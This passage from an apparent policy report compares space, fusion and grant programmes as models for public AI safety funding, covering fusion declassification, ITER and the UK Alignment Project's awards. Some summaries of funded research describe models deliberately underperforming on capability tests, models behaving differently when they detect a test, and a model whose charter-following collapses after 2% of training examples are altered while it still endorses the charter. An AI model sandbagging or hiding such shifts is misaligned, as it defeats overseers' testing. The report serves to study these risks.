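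Neither restriction changed NASA's duty to share its results. A programme can therefore keep its founding commitment to openness while other laws limit who may take part.

### The Space Station agreement

The International Space Station brought the United States and Russia into one programme. Fifteen governments signed its main agreement in January 1998: the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European countries that act together as one partner. Each partner builds its own parts of the station, keeps legal control over them and pays to run them, and the agreement did not create a common fund. Most contributions are in-kind (equipment or services instead of cash), as in the ITER fusion project.

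A partner's contribution determines how much of the station it may use. Europe built the Columbus laboratory and keeps 51% of its research space. NASA gets 46.7% in return for supplying power, transport and other services, and Canada gets 2.3% for its robotic equipment. Russia keeps all of its own section. The partners settle debts by barter where they can, and Europe paid part of its share of the running costs by flying cargo to the station.

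The agreement does not make research results public. Partners have to give each other the technical data they need to connect and operate their parts safely, but they can mark it as export-controlled, proprietary or classified, which limits what the recipient may do with it. No partner has to share data if its own laws forbid it. The partners must also respect the confidentiality of experimental data that passes through their communication systems. For patent purposes, an invention made in one part of the station counts as made in the country that registered that part.

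These terms suit a physical object that no partner could easily run alone. Russia and the United States kept operating the station together after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, partly because the Russian section did much of the work of keeping it in orbit and the American section supplied much of its power. AI research has no equivalent tie, because a government that leaves a joint project can take a copy of the software with it.

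### Apollo as a model for AI

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, reply that the Apollo programme is the better model. Matt Chessen is a former American diplomat, and Craig Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. They argue that secret, military development would make the public distrust AI, much as the association with bombs damaged nuclear power, and could push China into an arms race. They also think a country gains most when a technology spreads through its whole economy, which secrecy slows. They want an open civilian programme that would pay for education, practical uses of AI, new kinds of research, safety and security work, shared data,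 power stations and diplomacy with China.

Apollo shows that a government can run a huge strategic programme under civilian control and share much of the science. The evidence is weaker for the claim that Apollo and the Manhattan Project each took about 0.4% of economic output annually, which would be $100 billion a year today. The Congressional Research Service gives 0.4% as the share in each programme's peak year, and by its count an average year of Apollo cost less than half as much as the peak year, 1966.

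The programme's list of aims also makes it unlike Apollo, which had a single goal and a deadline. The Congressional Research Service compared Apollo with federal research on energy technology after the 1973 oil crisis. In 2008 dollars, the government spent $118 billion on energy research over 35 years and $98 billion on Apollo, yet observers generally consider the energy effort less successful. The service noted that energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and that private buyers had to want the new technology, whereas the government itself was the customer for the Moon rockets.

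On both counts AI safety is closer to energy. Everyone could see whether astronauts had landed on the Moon before 1970. Researchers have not agreed on what would count as achieving safe AI, and a model that passes every current test may still fail in a new setting or be replaced by a stronger model that needs new tests. NASA could also stop once Apollo had met its objectives, and its 1973 budget proposal requested no more money for the programme for that reason. NASA bought and flew its own spacecraft, whereas companies own the leading AI models and most of the computers that run them. A government can therefore pay for an excellent safety method and still see no benefit if the companies do not adopt it.

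More money also helps only when people know how to spend it. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, argue that a crash programme works once researchers have divided a problem into known parts that many teams can tackle at the same time. They suggest that even spending 40% of American output would probably not have produced an atomic bomb between 1932 and 1935, because physicists did not yet know which problems to solve. They also cite the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Pentagon's research agency spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 in pursuit of human-like AI, having misjudged how close that goal was.

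Levin and Maas were writing about building advanced AI, but their test also applies to safety research. Some of that research already divides into parts that many teams can work on in parallel, such as writing tests of models' hacking skill or searching models for hidden behaviour, and extra money would speed it up. Nobody has a comparable plan for ensuring that a system much more capable than its overseers has the right aims. A government could reasonably fund the first kind of work on a large scale while backing many small attempts at the second.

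Apollo's budget may be the hardest part to copy. Dreier (2026) writes in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* that the United States funded the programme "like a race it had to win". Apollo had cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars by its first landing, while Artemis, NASA's current programme to return to the Moon, should have cost about $105 billion by its first landing. Chessen and Martell hope for spending on Apollo's scale without a dangerous race against China, but Congress agreed to pay for Apollo because of a race.

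## What the fusion programmes show

NASA had a legal duty to share its results from the start, whereas research on nuclear fusion began in secret and governments later chose to open most of it. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei, usually forms of hydrogen, and releases a great deal of energy. It powers the Sun and the hydrogen bomb, and since the 1940s physicists have tried to control it well enough to generate electricity. They must heat the fuel until it becomes a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their nuclei. Contact with a solid wall would cool the plasma, so most designs confine it with magnetic fields.

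### Three secret programmes

The first three countries to build hydrogen bombs were also the first to work seriously on controlled fusion. British physicists patented a doughnut-shaped reactor in 1946 and were running experiments by 1949. Stalin approved the Soviet programme on 5 May 1951, and two months later the US Atomic Energy Commission signed a research contract with Princeton University. Both governments were reacting partly to a false claim by President Perón of Argentina, who had announced in March 1951 that a physicist in a secret laboratory there had achieved controlled fusion (Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov, 2001, *On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion*).

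The first purpose of the Soviet and American fusion programmes was to build reactors that could make material for nuclear weapons. Neutrons from a fusion reactor can turn other substances into tritium or uranium-233, which both have uses in such weapons. Andrei Sakharov, who worked on the Soviet hydrogen bomb, calculated that one large reactor could make up to 100 grams of tritium or 8 kilograms of uranium-233 a day.

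Secrecy was extreme even inside the Soviet institute that did the work. For a time its top-secret reports used "goo" for plasma, "altitude" for temperature and "jet" for a magnetic field. Officials took one leading theorist off the project in 1951, and dismissed him the next year, because he knew somebody who had emigrated. Vitaly Shafranov joined the programme in 1952 but could not read its founding reports, by Sakharov and Igor Tamm, until 1958.

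The three countries did much of the same work separately, and in all three the plasma kept escaping. The Soviet design became the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnetic coils and an electric current through the plasma together hold it in place. At Princeton, Lyman Spitzer invented the stellarator, which holds the plasma with twisted magnetic fields and doesn't need a current through it. American and Soviet physicists independently invented a third design, a straight tube with stronger magnetic fields at its ends.

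### From Harwell to Geneva

In the mid-1950s, Soviet physicists could rarely heat their plasmas above 30 electronvolts, or about 350,000 °C. A fusion power station needs more than 100 million °C.

Igor Kurchatov, who ran the Soviet atomic project, decided that fusion research had to come out of secrecy. In 1955 he held a conference that was still classified but open to scientists from many Soviet institutes. One of them, Boris Kadomtsev, gave up weapons work to join the programme and became one of its best theorists. Early in 1956 Kurchatov asked the Soviet leadership to declassify all fusion research, arguing that fusion power was purely peaceful and that developing it needed international cooperation. This account comes from a booklet that the UN's nuclear agency published for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1958 Geneva conference (IAEA 2008).

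On 25 April 1956, while visiting Britain with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, Kurchatov lectured at Harwell, the main British atomic research centre. He described Soviet experiments that sent powerful electric currents through gas, and he invited British physicists to his laboratories. A week later, a member of Parliament asked whether Britain could now tell the world as much about its own work (Hansard, 1956).

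The British and American governments opened up more slowly. They began sharing fusion information with each other in 1956, according to a newspaper report of the time, *Restrictions On Atomic Secrets Eased By Allies*. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions* (2002), the American government admitted in 1955 only that its fusion project existed, that it concerned hydrogen, and where the work was going on. In 1957 it released much of the basic theory and the older experiments, but held back any heating method that was a significant step towards a reactor. Physicists from the secret programmes got around the rules at a conference in Venice that June by giving papers on hot gases without mentioning fusion, and they recognised one another from the contents.

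In January 1958, Britain announced results from ZETA, a large doughnut-shaped machine at Harwell. The machine had apparently heated plasma to 300 electronvolts, about 3.5 million °C, and was producing neutrons, as fusion would. Sir John Cockcroft, the head of Harwell, told the press he was "90 per cent certain" that the neutrons came from fusion. Newspapers declared the discovery greater than Sputnik.

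Cockcroft was wrong, and within months Harwell announced that at least 95% of the neutrons came from some other source. Instabilities in the plasma had accelerated a few particles, which could produce neutrons while the rest of the plasma stayed too cool for useful fusion. Soviet physicists had made a similar discovery in 1952, when careful checks ended the hopes raised by neutrons from one of their own machines. Harwell had published its results in *Nature* before withdrawing the claim, so physicists elsewhere could study the machine. Shafranov and a colleague, whose job was to work out what ZETA was, had at first relied on newspaper reports and wrongly concluded that it resembled a tokamak.

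On 30 August 1958, just before a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, the American and British delegations announced that they had completely declassified their fusion programmes. The US statement was in the name of Lewis Strauss, whose fellow commissioners had earlier outvoted him three to one on approaching Britain about joint secrecy rules for fusion. The conference drew about 5,000 scientists from 67 countries and received 109 papers on fusion, including 65 from the United States, 14 from the Soviet Union and 9 from Britain. The Americans also shipped four real fusion devices to Geneva for a $4.5 million exhibit. Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet programme, told the conference that discussing the results internationally mattered more than any of the results, which had not brought fusion much closer.

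Declassification also opened the field to people whom secrecy had excluded. Eduard Hintz, a young German physicist, drove to Geneva with colleagues as an unofficial visitor, and they paid most of the cost themselves. Three years later his group presented results from its own machine. By 1971 it had heated a plasma to about 100 million °C, although that type of machine proved impractical for a power station. Hintz later agreed that progress had sped up partly because more qualified people could join in.

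But scientists were still not free to deal with foreigners as they liked. When the Soviet physicist Mikhail Ioffe won an American prize for his fusion work, his superiors made him refuse it.

### Why governments gave up the secrets

Nobody has found a full record of Kurchatov's reasons. ITER, the international fusion project, suggests in its history of the Harwell lecture that he probably thought fusion was too hard for any one country, and that he enjoyed showing the British how advanced Soviet science was. According to the IAEA, all three governments wanted help from the world's scientists once they saw how far away a working reactor was. Politics also helped, since Khrushchev's visit came during a brief thaw in the Cold War.

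Magnetic fusion had also lost most of its military value. The weapons states could already make tritium in fission reactors, and a magnetic fusion machine was too large and weak to be a bomb. When the United States declassified the programme in 1958, it kept any fusion device with a use in weapons secret. The three countries had also independently developed such similar methods that each had little left to hide from the others.

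Explanations of the 1958 decision usually include both difficulty and military irrelevance. Laser fusion makes it possible to separate the two factors because it was just as difficult but much closer to weapons research.

### The secret half of fusion

In laser fusion, powerful beams crush a tiny capsule of fuel so quickly that it should burn before it flies apart. A hydrogen bomb also compresses and burns its fuel in an instant. The National Research Council's *Second Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1990) explained that the American work belonged to the nuclear weapons programme because the basic physics of heating, crushing and burning the fuel was the same. The fusion programme had cost $2.52 billion since 1963. In the 1989 financial year, a fifth of the experiments on its largest laser, Nova, concerned weapons physics.

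As of 1990, no laser was powerful enough to ignite a capsule. If difficulty alone had persuaded governments to share their work, laser fusion would have been open too. Under a classification bulletin from the Atomic Energy Commission, AEC (1969), work on holding a plasma with electromagnetic fields alone was unclassified, but work on squeezing it with moving solid or liquid material was secret.

In laser fusion, secrecy depended largely on how the fuel was compressed. In "direct drive", the beams strike the fuel capsule. In "indirect drive", they heat the inside of a small hollow container, which fills with X-rays that crush the capsule. Indirect drive reveals more about hydrogen bombs, which use X-rays from a first explosion to compress separate fusion fuel. The CIA's *Science and Weapons Review* (1993) reported that most direct-drive research was unclassified, while the nuclear weapons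 states kept most of their indirect-drive research secret.

Japan, which had no nuclear weapons programme to protect, was doing advanced indirect-drive research. In December 1993 the US Department of Energy decided to declassify parts of the American work. In its announcement, the department noted that foreign researchers were publishing results that Americans had often obtained earlier but could not publish, according to Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994). By then American scientists were losing credit for their discoveries because of secrecy that withheld little from anyone else.

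The new rules defined what was secret partly by numbers, opening most information about laboratory capsules less than a centimetre across that absorbed less than 10 megajoules of energy. Information about capsules that imitated particular weapons stayed secret, as did most results from classified computer programs. Specialists have to write such a rule, but a researcher can apply it before starting an experiment. Magnetic fusion research went from the first small disclosures in 1955 to complete declassification in 1959, while the government released laser fusion research piece by piece from 1972 to 1998.

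### A British thermometer in Moscow

The most famous benefit of opening magnetic fusion came a decade after Geneva. In 1965, Artsimovich said that Soviet tokamaks held their plasma about ten times longer than a widely accepted formula allowed, but Spitzer did not find the evidence conclusive. The Soviet team went further at a conference in Novosibirsk in the summer of 1968, claiming that its T-3 tokamak had reached about 10 million °C and held the plasma for more than 10 milliseconds, ten times as long as any other kind of machine.

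Many Western physicists doubted it. Energy Encyclopedia's *Tokamak Invention* notes that the Soviet team had worked out the temperature indirectly. ZETA had also made physicists wary of being fooled again. British scientists at Culham, a fusion laboratory near Harwell, had spent five years developing a more direct method. They fired a laser through the plasma and measured the light that bounced off its electrons. A fast-moving electron changes the colour of the light it scatters, so a hotter plasma spreads the laser's single colour over a wider range. The brightness of the scattered light gives the number of electrons.

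Artsimovich invited the British to bring their laser to Moscow. ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer* tells how four Culham scientists and a technician set up there in the spring of 1969 with five tonnes of equipment. They needed top-level clearance, according to the UK Atomic Energy Authority's *Mission to Moscow*. Their hosts let them open T-3 and fit windows for the laser, and the two teams worked together through technical faults and tension.

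By early August the British team had measured 88 plasma shots, the short pulses in which the machine ran. Most of the temperatures were around 10 million °C. In November *Nature* published *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969), which reported electron temperatures from 100 to 1,000 electronvolts at densities of 10 to 30 trillion electrons per cubic centimetre. The results agreed with those from other techniques wherever the team could compare them directly.

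That settled the argument, and Princeton decided at once to convert its main stellarator into a tokamak. The converted machine matched T-3's results six months later, and laboratories in France, Japan and Germany also took up the design. Exchanging papers could not have settled the argument, because the sceptics already had the Soviet figures and did not believe them. They needed people they trusted to take their own instrument to T-3. The Soviet side took a risk, since a low reading would have embarrassed it in front of the whole field.

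### ITER, an experiment with seven owners

The tokamak is also the basis of ITER, the world's largest fusion experiment, under construction at Cadarache in southern France. The project began at the Geneva summit in November 1985, when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed to President Reagan that their countries develop fusion power together. The Soviet Union, the United States, Japan and the European Community started joint design work in 1988. The United States pulled out in the late 1990s, when Congress stopped funding the project, and returned in 2003. China and South Korea joined that year and India in 2005. In November 2006, all seven members, with Russia in the Soviet Union's place, signed the agreement to build ITER.

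Europe, which counts as one member, bears about 45% of the construction cost, and the other six members bear about 9% each. Members contribute roughly nine-tenths of this in kind, by having their own companies make parts of the machine and shipping them to France. They wanted this arrangement so that their industries would learn to build fusion reactors and most of the money would stay at home.

The ITER agreement commits the members to spreading the knowledge they create as widely as is appropriate, a commitment similar to the one in NASA's founding law. Whoever makes an invention while working on ITER owns it, but must let all the members use it free of charge in publicly funded fusion research. For commercial fusion, the owner must license it to the other members on equal terms and may charge. Members can also protect confidential know-how they had before the project. A country outside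 ITER can read what its scientists publish but has no right to these licences, so part of what ITER produces is shared among its members but is not a full public good.

These rules have not yet faced much commercial pressure, because nobody sells fusion power, but that may change. In December 2026 the European Commission published a strategy for turning decades of public research into an industrial advantage, with laws and finance for commercial plants in place by 2034, according to *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026). Members that expect to compete may classify more of their knowledge as earlier, confidential know-how.

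### Eighteen years late

When the members signed the agreement in 2006, they expected ITER to produce its first plasma in 2016 and construction to cost about €5 billion. Later plans moved the first plasma to 2019 and then to 2025. In 2024 the project's managers proposed starting research in 2034 and using the full fusion fuel, a mixture of two forms of hydrogen, in 2039. They estimated the extra cost at about €5 billion.

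The European Court of Auditors warned in October 2025 that Europe's contribution to ITER had risen by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion, Feore reports. That is five times the 2006 estimate of construction costs for all members combined, though the two figures are not directly comparable because prices have risen and they may not cover the same work. Nobody can give a reliable total cost for ITER because each member pays its own manufacturers in its own currency and does not have to tell the others what a part cost.

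In-kind contributions added to the delay because ITER's managers were responsible for the machine but did not control most of the money. Each member has an agency that signs contracts with its own companies. If the central team changed a design, a member's agency had to pay more, and the two sides had to negotiate before work continued. The members also split up some components so that several countries would gain experience making them. The vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that holds the plasma, has nine sectors that must fit together precisely. South Korea made four of them and Europe made five.

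The first sectors to arrive, from South Korea, had edges that were slightly the wrong shape for welding. ITER also found cracks in the cooling pipes of heat shields from another supplier. In 2023 it had to lift out a section it had already installed. In-kind supply was only one cause of delay. The pandemic also closed factories, and nobody had built a machine like this before. A single customer with a single budget would therefore have made mistakes too, but it could have decided more quickly who would fix them and who would pay.

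Assembly has gone better lately. In July 2026 ITER installed the sixth of nine modules almost six months ahead of schedule (World Nuclear News, *In pictures*, 2026). Each module is a vessel sector with its magnets and heat shield. A European agency and three companies finished Europe's last vessel sector by October (World Nuclear News, *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector*, 2026). ITER installed the seventh module on 25 and 26 November with less than 5 cm to spare on either side, and the last two should follow by mid-2027 (Voltgrid News, *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift*, 2026).

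The arrangement that slowed ITER has also helped to keep its members in the project. Russia still takes part despite European sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine, as Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes. Other members depend on Russian-made parts, and under the agreement a member that withdraws still owes its share of the construction cost.

### Which lessons fit AI

Governments can keep part of a science secret and open the rest. Fusion officials restricted the work they thought would help somebody build a weapon, and they revised the restrictions as that judgement changed. A public AI programme could similarly publish its research on detecting deceptive models and restrict experiments on how much a model helps with making a pathogen. Separating safe work from dangerous work would be harder in AI. A tokamak cannot turn into a bomb, but one AI model can write software,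 teach biology and look for weaknesses in a bank's computers, and a method that improves it at one of these tasks may improve it at all of them.

The Moscow measurement is a good precedent for testing AI systems across borders. A government that doubts a rival's safety claims could send its own specialists, with their own tests, to work on the developer's premises. They would need to do more than query the model as customers do, just as the British had to cut windows into T-3. The developer could keep the model's weights in the building. One new difficulty is that some AI models, unlike a plasma, behave differently when they detect a test.

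The biggest difference is how long it takes to use a result. A government that read every paper from Geneva in 1958 still had to build a large machine and train people to run it, and even then it got no weapon and no electricity. Publishing therefore carried little risk. Somebody who reads about a way round an AI model's safeguards may be able to use it the same afternoon. A published tool for attacking models is as hard to recall as a downloaded model. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody can make users of an openly released model install a corrected version, so a later fix may not help. The success of open fusion research is therefore weak evidence for publishing results like these.

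Fast copying also helps defenders. Princeton needed six months and a large existing machine to repeat T-3's results, but every AI company could be using a good method for catching a misbehaving model within weeks. Public spending on such a method can therefore bring benefits much sooner than spending on fusion.

ITER is a less useful model for AI, although *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites it as a precedent for an international safety project. ITER's members needed in-kind contributions to share out the manufacturing of one enormous machine, whereas an AI safety laboratory mainly needs researchers, computing and access to models. Members could safely contribute computing in kind, because data centres do not have to fit together like the parts of a reactor, but a common cash budget would let the director hire people and change direction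 without asking seven governments. ITER's rules on inventions would transfer more easily, if members extended the free research licence to everyone. Its timetable would be too slow, because ITER took 21 years from the first summit to a signed agreement, and AI models go out of date in months.

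## How competitive grants work

In a competitive grant programme, a funder publishes a call for research on a topic, researchers send in proposals, reviewers compare them, and the funder pays for the best. The winners do the work at their own universities or companies. Most publicly funded science can be organised this way, without a dedicated agency or a shared international facility. AISI's Alignment Project, which opened for applications on 30 July 2025, is one example.

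### The funders and their questions

The Alignment Project started with a little over £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, when AISI announced the first winners in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Sixteen organisations back it, including British research funders, the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, foundations, investors and four companies: OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total. Some of the support comes in kind, such as cloud computing from Amazon Web Services. Start-ups can also receive venture capital in exchange for shares.

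The programme covers two research questions. The first is how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try to, which researchers call AI control. The second is how to design systems that do not try. AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists open problems by academic discipline, so that an economist or mathematician new to AI safety can go straight to the familiar part. The Alignment Project said on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, that it had deliberately picked areas it thought the field underrated. The list is most detailed where AISI's own teams had already worked, especially on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. AISI warned applicants not to read the extra detail as a ranking, but those in the other areas had less guidance.

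Governance researchers could apply too. Asked during the call whether it would accept studies of policy and international relations, AISI replied in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that non-technical proposals were welcome if they fitted the priorities and passed the selection criteria. That condition excludes much governance research, because both priority questions are about how AI systems behave. A study of the incentives that keep an AI system honest would fit, but a study of how two governments could verify a treaty probably would not.

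### From 800 forms to 60 grants

AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed applicants up to 500 words on the first form for the problem, 500 for the deliverables and timetable, and 200 for the budget. AISI received more than 800 forms from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It had planned to reply to applicants a week after the 10 September deadline. At full length, 800 forms would total almost a million words, although reviewers could start on early submissions before the deadline.

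Reviewers asked whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to be of practical use, and whether the team could deliver it. A proposal had to meet all five criteria. AISI shortlisted 101 proposals, about one in eight.

Each shortlisted team then had four weeks to write a full application with help from a research sponsor, an AISI researcher who advised on methods, risks and budget. Sponsors did not sit on the panel that assessed the applications, so no panel member judged a proposal they had helped to write. Each of the other funders could also score the applications by its own criteria before the final decisions.

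Sixty projects won funding, which was 59% of the shortlist and at most 7.5% of all applications. Grants normally ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the average was £450,000 if the whole £27 million went to these projects. The winners came from eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*.

AISI also had its research sponsors review the first forms, which made the panel's independence less important. AISI, which had written the research agenda, therefore turned away seven of every eight applicants, and the panel chose among teams that had a better than even chance of funding. Specialists are good at spotting a hopeless plan, but they may also be quick to reject one that contradicts their own approach. Separate scoring helps a little, since a proposal that AISI ranks low may appeal to another funder, but only if it reaches the shortlist.

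Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in such a small field. AISI lists the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among the experts who guide the programme's research focus, and LawZero, the non-profit he founded, won a grant. AISI's procedure considers conflicts from the first stage. A stricter rule excluding every adviser's organisation would lose some of the strongest applicants.

Competitions also use up the time of people who lose. If the short form took a team three working days and the full application another fifteen, applicants spent about 3,900 days, or 17 working years, on the round. If all 800 had written full applications, the total would have been more than 60 years. The short form therefore saved a great deal of effort, but most applicants were rejected on the basis of 1,200 words and received no individual feedback.

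### What the winners have published

One grant went to economists who study mechanism design, the theory of how to set rules so that people with private information and their own aims still produce a good result. An auction is the usual example. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies the theory to AI systems whose aims and abilities are both unknown.

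They start from the premise that a capable model can hide its abilities but a weak one cannot fake them. In their simplest setting, a human wants an AI system to choose an action *a* that matches the true state of the world, *θ*, and loses (*a* − *θ*)². The system has a bias *b*, so it prefers *θ* + *b*. If it is free to choose and its bias is 2, the human loses 4. The human can test the system before deciding which actions to permit.

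The value of testing depends on whether more capable models are more or less biased. If they are less biased, the human can do as well as someone who knew everything about the model, because a capable model gets more freedom by showing its ability and a weak, biased one cannot fake the results. If they are more biased, a capable model that did well would face tighter limits, so it does badly on purpose. Testing is then useless, and the human's best policy is to set the same limits for every model.

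This matters because AI companies rely partly on such tests to decide how widely to release a model. Bergemann and colleagues call their examples deliberately simple, and they ran no experiments, so the paper does not settle which of the two cases describes today's models, but it identifies a quantity that experimenters should try to measure. The grant also got prominent economists working on a safety problem, as the agenda was designed to do.

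LawZero's more ambitious project, "Scientist AI", would estimate how likely a statement is to be true without pursuing any goals of its own. Ordinary language models learn by imitating human text, and may pick up human aims as well as knowledge. Scientist AI would first turn its sources into records of who claimed what, so that "a newspaper reported that the drug works" stays separate from "the drug works". Its training would never reward a prediction for what happened after somebody acted on it. A guardrail would withhold any answer that the system estimated would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount.

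*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) proves an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous system of this kind. The limit is the largest share of dangerous systems among equally accurate ones before training, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If one in a billion were dangerous at the start and training raised the share at most a thousandfold, the chance would be no more than one in a million.

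The proof takes a few lines of algebra if the second number is assumed to have a limit. It is harder to show that both numbers are small, and the paper offers arguments for this but no measurements. It also leaves for later work the software that would separate claims from facts. Bengio proposed the design in 2025, before LawZero won the grant, so it is hard to tell how much the money contributed.

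A third project, also supported by Coefficient Giving, produced the most immediately useful result. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested a method in which developers train a model on documents about how it should behave before they teach it particular tasks. An open-weight model had to choose ships for trade routes, either by following a charter of rules or by maximising profit. The researchers trained it on 190 million tokens (pieces of words) about the charter, and then on 8,192 practice examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

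The team then repeated the experiment with 164 of the practice examples, or 2%, changed to favour profit. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time, but it still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so a tester who only talked to it would have missed the change. Baines and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies may use the method differently, but any developer that relies on it can now check for this weakness without having to fund the research that found it.

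These papers appeared within about seven months of AISI's announcement, which is too soon to judge a portfolio of 60. They do show one advantage of competitive grants over a single large project, which is that a funder can back an economic theory, a new kind of AI and a test of an existing method without guessing which will work.

### Quick starts and late payments

AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly and six to 24 months for those funded by others. The default in AISI's *How to apply* is a year. Short projects suit a field in which a new model can make last year's experiment obsolete, but they favour questions that a team can answer quickly. The limits were flexible, though. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Germany announced that the UK's science department had agreed to pay five full-time researchers there for two years. They are studying how AI models detect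 that they are being tested, and the institute has promised to make the results open source.

Winners were supposed to start within two weeks of signing the agreement. One applicant objected that nobody could recruit a researcher in that time, and that every week of hiring would shorten an already short project. AISI answered that teams could include hiring time in their plans and, if necessary, ask for a later start. The terms still favour groups that already have the right people. Grants could pay a doctoral student for work on the project, but could not cover a full four-year PhD or training. A programme on these terms mostly funds existing researchers to work on safety and does little to ease the shortage of qualified people.

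In *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, AISI promised that its grants would cover all of a project's eligible costs, including a share of rent and administration. However, the timing of the payments was a problem for small teams.

Under the standard agreement of DSIT, AISI's parent science department, a recipient pays its costs first and then claims them back. It must claim by the tenth working day of the following month, and DSIT pays within 30 days of approving the claim. A team that spends an average grant of £450,000 evenly over a year spends £37,500 a month. It may not be repaid for March until the middle of May. By then it has also paid for April and half of May, so it needs about £94,000 of its own money to keep going. A university can easily cover that, but a non-profit with four employees may not be able to. AISI would consider a single advance payment, but only in exceptional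 cases. Teams abroad also bore the exchange-rate risk.

Under this programme's grant letter, either side can end the grant for any reason with 30 working days' notice (about six weeks), rather than the three months in the department's template. If the department ends a grant, it does not pay the cost of dismissing staff. It can also change the project's scope or budget with reasonable notice, but the researchers need its agreement to change the work. AISI told applicants that these terms were not negotiable. Other funders in the coalition could set their own terms, and any limits on publication depended on the funder and the project.

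Paying after the work is done protects taxpayers if a team fails to deliver, and a funder that can stop a project need not spend another year on a question that the release of a newer model has already settled. But the host organisation carries most of the risk. A careful university may respond by offering short contracts, which makes it harder to attract researchers whom AI companies also want to hire. A longer notice period and one routine advance payment would cost the government little, since it could still stop the work and reclaim unspent money.

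### Smaller grants, and the nearest thing to governance research

AISI's other two schemes offer less money per project. The Challenge Fund awards £50,000 to £200,000 for research on AI misuse, on safeguards and on risks to systems such as finance and energy. According to AISI, applicants can expect a first answer within two to four weeks, then spend about two weeks with a sponsor and wait up to four more weeks for a decision. The whole process takes at most about ten weeks, roughly as long as the Alignment Project allowed for grants up to five times as large.

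The Systemic AI Safety Grants, the institute's first scheme, come closest to governance research. They fund work on what happens when hospitals, banks, power grids and other institutions come to depend on AI. A bank's AI system might work as intended and still cause trouble if every other bank used the same system and they all sold assets at once. The scheme aimed to bring together the economists, regulators, engineers and computer scientists needed to prevent such problems.

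The scheme funded 20 projects, on subjects including AI-generated misinformation and the protection of critical infrastructure (Cummings, 2026, *UK AISI Awards 20 Systemic AI Safety Grants*). Cummings puts the total at about £4 million, the most that 20 grants could cost at the maximum of £200,000 each. Even at that figure, the scheme is less than a sixth the size of the Alignment Project. AISI described these as first-phase grants, and larger awards were supposed to follow.

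*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), another study that AISI paid for, outside the Alignment Project's agenda, is one example of how this kind of research can be open. It used AI to find and classify 24,189 passages about AI in companies' annual reports. The researchers published the code, prompts and classified passages under licences that let anyone reuse them, but did not republish the full reports. A regulator could use the data to see which industries admit to depending on AI, and a critic could check the classifications.

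None of these schemes asks directly for ways to verify an international agreement. A call that did would probably attract different applicants.

### The American programme

Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a joint programme of the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy, took a narrower approach. The two funders planned to spend about $20 million on research into systems that rely on machine learning, such as self-driving cars. They asked researchers to establish with high confidence that a whole system was safe, not only one of its parts. This requirement suited engineers and mathematicians who could state exactly what a safe system must never do, but it suited language models less well because nobody can list everything a chatbot should not say.

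The American programme relied on the foundation's usual process, in which outside academics review finished proposals. Applicants had no sponsor to help them, but the funder had less influence over what they proposed. The foundation's grants commonly last about three years, which is long enough for a professor to take on a doctoral student. A British project of six months or a year is too short for that.

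The foundation announced the first awards, worth $10.9 million, in autumn 2023. It took a second set of proposals in January 2024 and then closed the call. A research group that hires people on a grant needs new funding when the grant ends, and it cannot count on getting that from a programme with only one or two rounds. The Alignment Project's winners may face the same difficulty, because the second round AISI planned for summer 2026 did not open.

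## Directed programmes and government laboratories

In a grant competition, researchers propose ideas and the funder chooses among them. A government that already knows what it wants can steer the work more closely. It can appoint a programme director, an official who sets one technical goal, chooses teams to work on its parts, and can redirect or stop them. Or it can hire researchers and run its own laboratory.

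The model for directed programmes is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, which the US founded in the months after Sputnik. The British government followed that model when it created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, once led a DARPA programme on software that attackers cannot break into.

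### Safeguarded AI and its gatekeeper

ARIA's main programme on AI safety has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, a software engineer who had spent years on the idea that mathematics could guarantee an AI system's good behaviour. He wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check other AI systems' proposed actions before anyone relied on them.

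Suppose a company wants an AI system to run a power grid. Engineers first write a mathematical model of how the grid behaves, then a safety specification, such as a limit on the chance of a blackout. The AI system supplies a way of controlling the grid and a certificate, which is evidence that the controls meet the specification. A small, trusted program checks the certificate, so the engineers don't have to trust the AI system.

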